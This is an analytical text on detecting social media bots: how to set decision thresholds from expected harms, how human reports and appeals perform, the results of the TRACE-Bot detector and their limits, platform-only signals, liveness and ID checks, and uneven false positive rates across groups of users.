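Suppose that wrongly flagging a human does harm a, leaving a bot alone does harm b, and an account is a bot with probability p. Flagging the account has an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of p × b. Flagging is the better choice when

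p > a ÷ (a + b).

If suspending a real person is 19 times as harmful as leaving a bot active, the threshold for suspension is 0.95. If giving a real person a short check is a quarter as harmful as leaving a bot active, the threshold for the check is 0.2. A platform can use both thresholds. Bot B's probability was 0.85 after correcting for a platform where one account in ten is a bot, so it would get the check but not a suspension. The local newspaper that joined six months ago has a corrected probability of 0.55, so one of its editors would also have to complete the check.

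The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities on the platform where the detector is used. The platform must also put numbers on the harms, though it doesn't suffer the harm of a wrongful suspension. Still, if it writes those numbers down, others can dispute them, whereas a default threshold of 0.5 leaves them unstated.

A bot score shows little about how much evidence it is based on. An account with two posts and an account with 2,000 can both score 0.6. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Gangani and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors don't provide any measure of uncertainty. A practical response is to add a third verdict, "not enough data", for accounts with very short histories.

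Immediately blocking an account stops its spam but also shows the operator which action triggered the block. Removing accounts in batches hides this but leaves them active for longer. X's fast response probably limits the damage from each new method, but it may also be one reason that its most persistent spammer adapts so quickly.

### Human review and appeals

People notice different things than detectors do. In the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, participants' reports agreed with the detectors' verdicts hardly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0 and 0.09. The share of bots also rose with the number of reports, from 17% among accounts that nobody reported to 47% among those with one report and 63% among those with two. But participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots, so a platform that relied on reports alone would have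 missed almost half of the bots.

Combining the two sources helped a little. The team's highest reported F1 was 0.801, but that combination's published precision (0.741) and recall (0.746) imply an F1 of about 0.74. Another combination, whose figures are consistent, raised precision from 0.831 to 0.871 with the same recall of 0.675. At the published rates, it would wrongly flag about eight of the roughly 76 humans in the comparison instead of eleven. About half the accounts in the comparison were bots, compared with 26% on the whole network, so precision would be lower in use.

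Participants who were native English speakers had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.15 for the others. The topics were American political debates, so knowledge of the country may explain some of this gap. The gap suggests that platforms should choose reviewers who know the language and politics of the accounts they judge. Nobody told participants whether their reports were right, and they didn't improve over the five days. Professional moderators would need that feedback.

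Appeals correct some of the remaining mistakes. During X's July campaign, one user received a spam notice, requested a review and had the account back about 12 hours later, according to Montti. Successful appeals also give the platform labelled examples of humans who look like bots, which are otherwise hard to get. Appeals can't be used to measure the false positive rate, though, because people who have lost interest in an account or can't follow an appeal form in a foreign language won't appeal, and bot operators with valuable accounts will.

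### Newer detectors with more signals

A developer can add new signals to a classifier instead of updating it on the same features. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a detector for bots that write with language models. GPT-2, an older language model, converts the text of an account's profile into numbers. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, processes numerical features, including follower counts, the scores that two detectors of AI-written text give the account's posts, and how well its sequence of posts, retweets and replies compresses. A second small network combines the two outputs to classify the account.

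The team trained TRACE-Bot on a random 60% of the accounts in each of two datasets and tested it on 20%. One dataset contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and as many humans from collections made in 2017–19. The other, BotSim-24, contains 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 humans. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the fox8 test accounts and 97.50% of the BotSim-24 ones. The best of the 11 older detectors reached 98.03% and 97.00%, a difference of about two accounts on each test set.

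The team also retrained the detector with some of its signals removed. The table gives its accuracy.

| Signals used | Fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour sequence | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Behaviour and AI-text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The profile alone works as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, so the new signals added nothing measurable on these accounts. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the detector needs all three. The profiles may be so informative because of how the datasets were built. The fox8 bots and the humans come from different years, and the simulated bots in BotSim-24 don't have real users' profiles.

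The extra signals might still help against an operator who buys accounts with convincing profiles. On fox8, behaviour and AI-text scores together still classified 93% of accounts correctly. The team describes TRACE-Bot as robust against advanced bots, but its tests of this only varied the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to humans. A better test would give the bots human profile values and measure how much recall the other signals preserve.

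More complex detectors also have weaknesses. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, August 2026) showed that attackers can mislead detectors built on language models, and *RoBCtrl* (October 2025) showed the same for neural detectors that use the follow network.

### Signals that only the platform has

All the detectors described so far use information that a bot operator can also see. Twitter's engineers wrote in *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) that spammers could use the company's APIs to get almost all the information its anti-spam systems had, whereas email providers keep such data private. They also had to judge posts without delaying them, while an email provider can hold a message for tens of seconds without anyone noticing. Speed matters in detecting trigger bots, which post their replies in bursts lasting between 15 seconds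 and five minutes.

A platform can also collect data that never appears on a profile, such as each login's network address and device type, the phone number and email address used to register, and how quickly the sign-up form was completed. Two hundred accounts with different photos and posts may all log in from the same server. To hide the connection, the operator has to rent many addresses and imitate many devices, which adds a cost for every account.

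These signals can also mislead. Students in a dormitory or customers of one mobile network may share an address, and people who hide their address from a repressive government look much like bot operators who hide theirs from the platform. Outside researchers don't have the data to check how often such mistakes happen.

### Asking the account holder for proof

A platform can also ask for proof that an account's user is human instead of inferring it from features. X's liveness check of October 2026, for example, accepts a selfie video or a Face ID scan. Copying a human's feature values doesn't help a bot pass this check. But the platform still uses features to choose which accounts to check, so a bot that the detector scores as human won't be checked.

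The check shows that a person was present for a moment, not that this person writes the posts. An operator could pay someone to pass it for each account. At a minute per check and $5 an hour, this would cost about eight cents per account, close to the average price of phone verification. Comparing faces across accounts would make this harder, but Face ID gives an app only the result of the match, so the platform has no faces to compare.

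Other checks confirm more about an account's owner but require the owner to provide more. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company compares a selfie with the photos on a person's profile, usually within a minute, and then deletes the facial data. If the match fails or the person refuses facial recognition, an employee may review the selfie or an identity document. An account without photos of its owner can't pass the automatic comparison. X's *ID Verification Policy & Privacy* describes a check that a real person with valid identification owns the account. This check makes large botnets expensive, but it excludes people who have no documents or need to stay anonymous, and a verified owner can still let software write the posts.

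Biometric checks also create a risk for everyone who takes them. When X's privacy policy first allowed it to collect biometric data, Amnesty International objected in *X's new policy risks violating right to privacy for millions* (2023) that the policy didn't clearly explain how the company would store the data or prevent misuse. Amnesty put X's users at more than 500 million. If X wrongly suspected 1% of them, it would ask more than 5 million people for proof.

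### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detectors misclassify some groups of users more often than others. Earlier tests found that they gave high bot scores to people who posted in several languages, activists who used many hashtags, and newcomers with a single post. *FATe of Bots* (2026) examines such problems in terms of fairness, accountability and transparency. It surveys the datasets behind existing detectors and draws on discussions of what happened to people classified as bots.

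An overall false positive rate can hide these differences. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of 9,000 people who post in one language and 15% of 1,000 who post in several. The overall rate is only 3.3%, but 150 of the 330 people flagged by mistake belong to the smaller group. An operator should report the rate for each group it can identify, including languages, new accounts and organisations.

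Correcting the imbalance is harder than measuring it. The operator could set a higher threshold for people who post in several languages, but bots would then have a reason to post in several languages too. Adding more of these people's accounts to the training data avoids this problem as long as some other feature separates them from bots. If none does, the operator can use a milder response than suspension, such as a liveness check.

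A detector can also flag people because of what bots do to them. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that in August 2017 Twitter temporarily suspended the reporter Joseph Cox after hundreds of bots followed his account within a short time. Cox had just published a story about suspicious pro-Kremlin bots. At current prices, an attacker could send a critic 1,000 fake followers for about $20. Attackers can therefore exploit some features that depend on other accounts to make a human look like a bot. Whom an account follows is safer evidence than who follows it, because only the owner controls whom the account follows.
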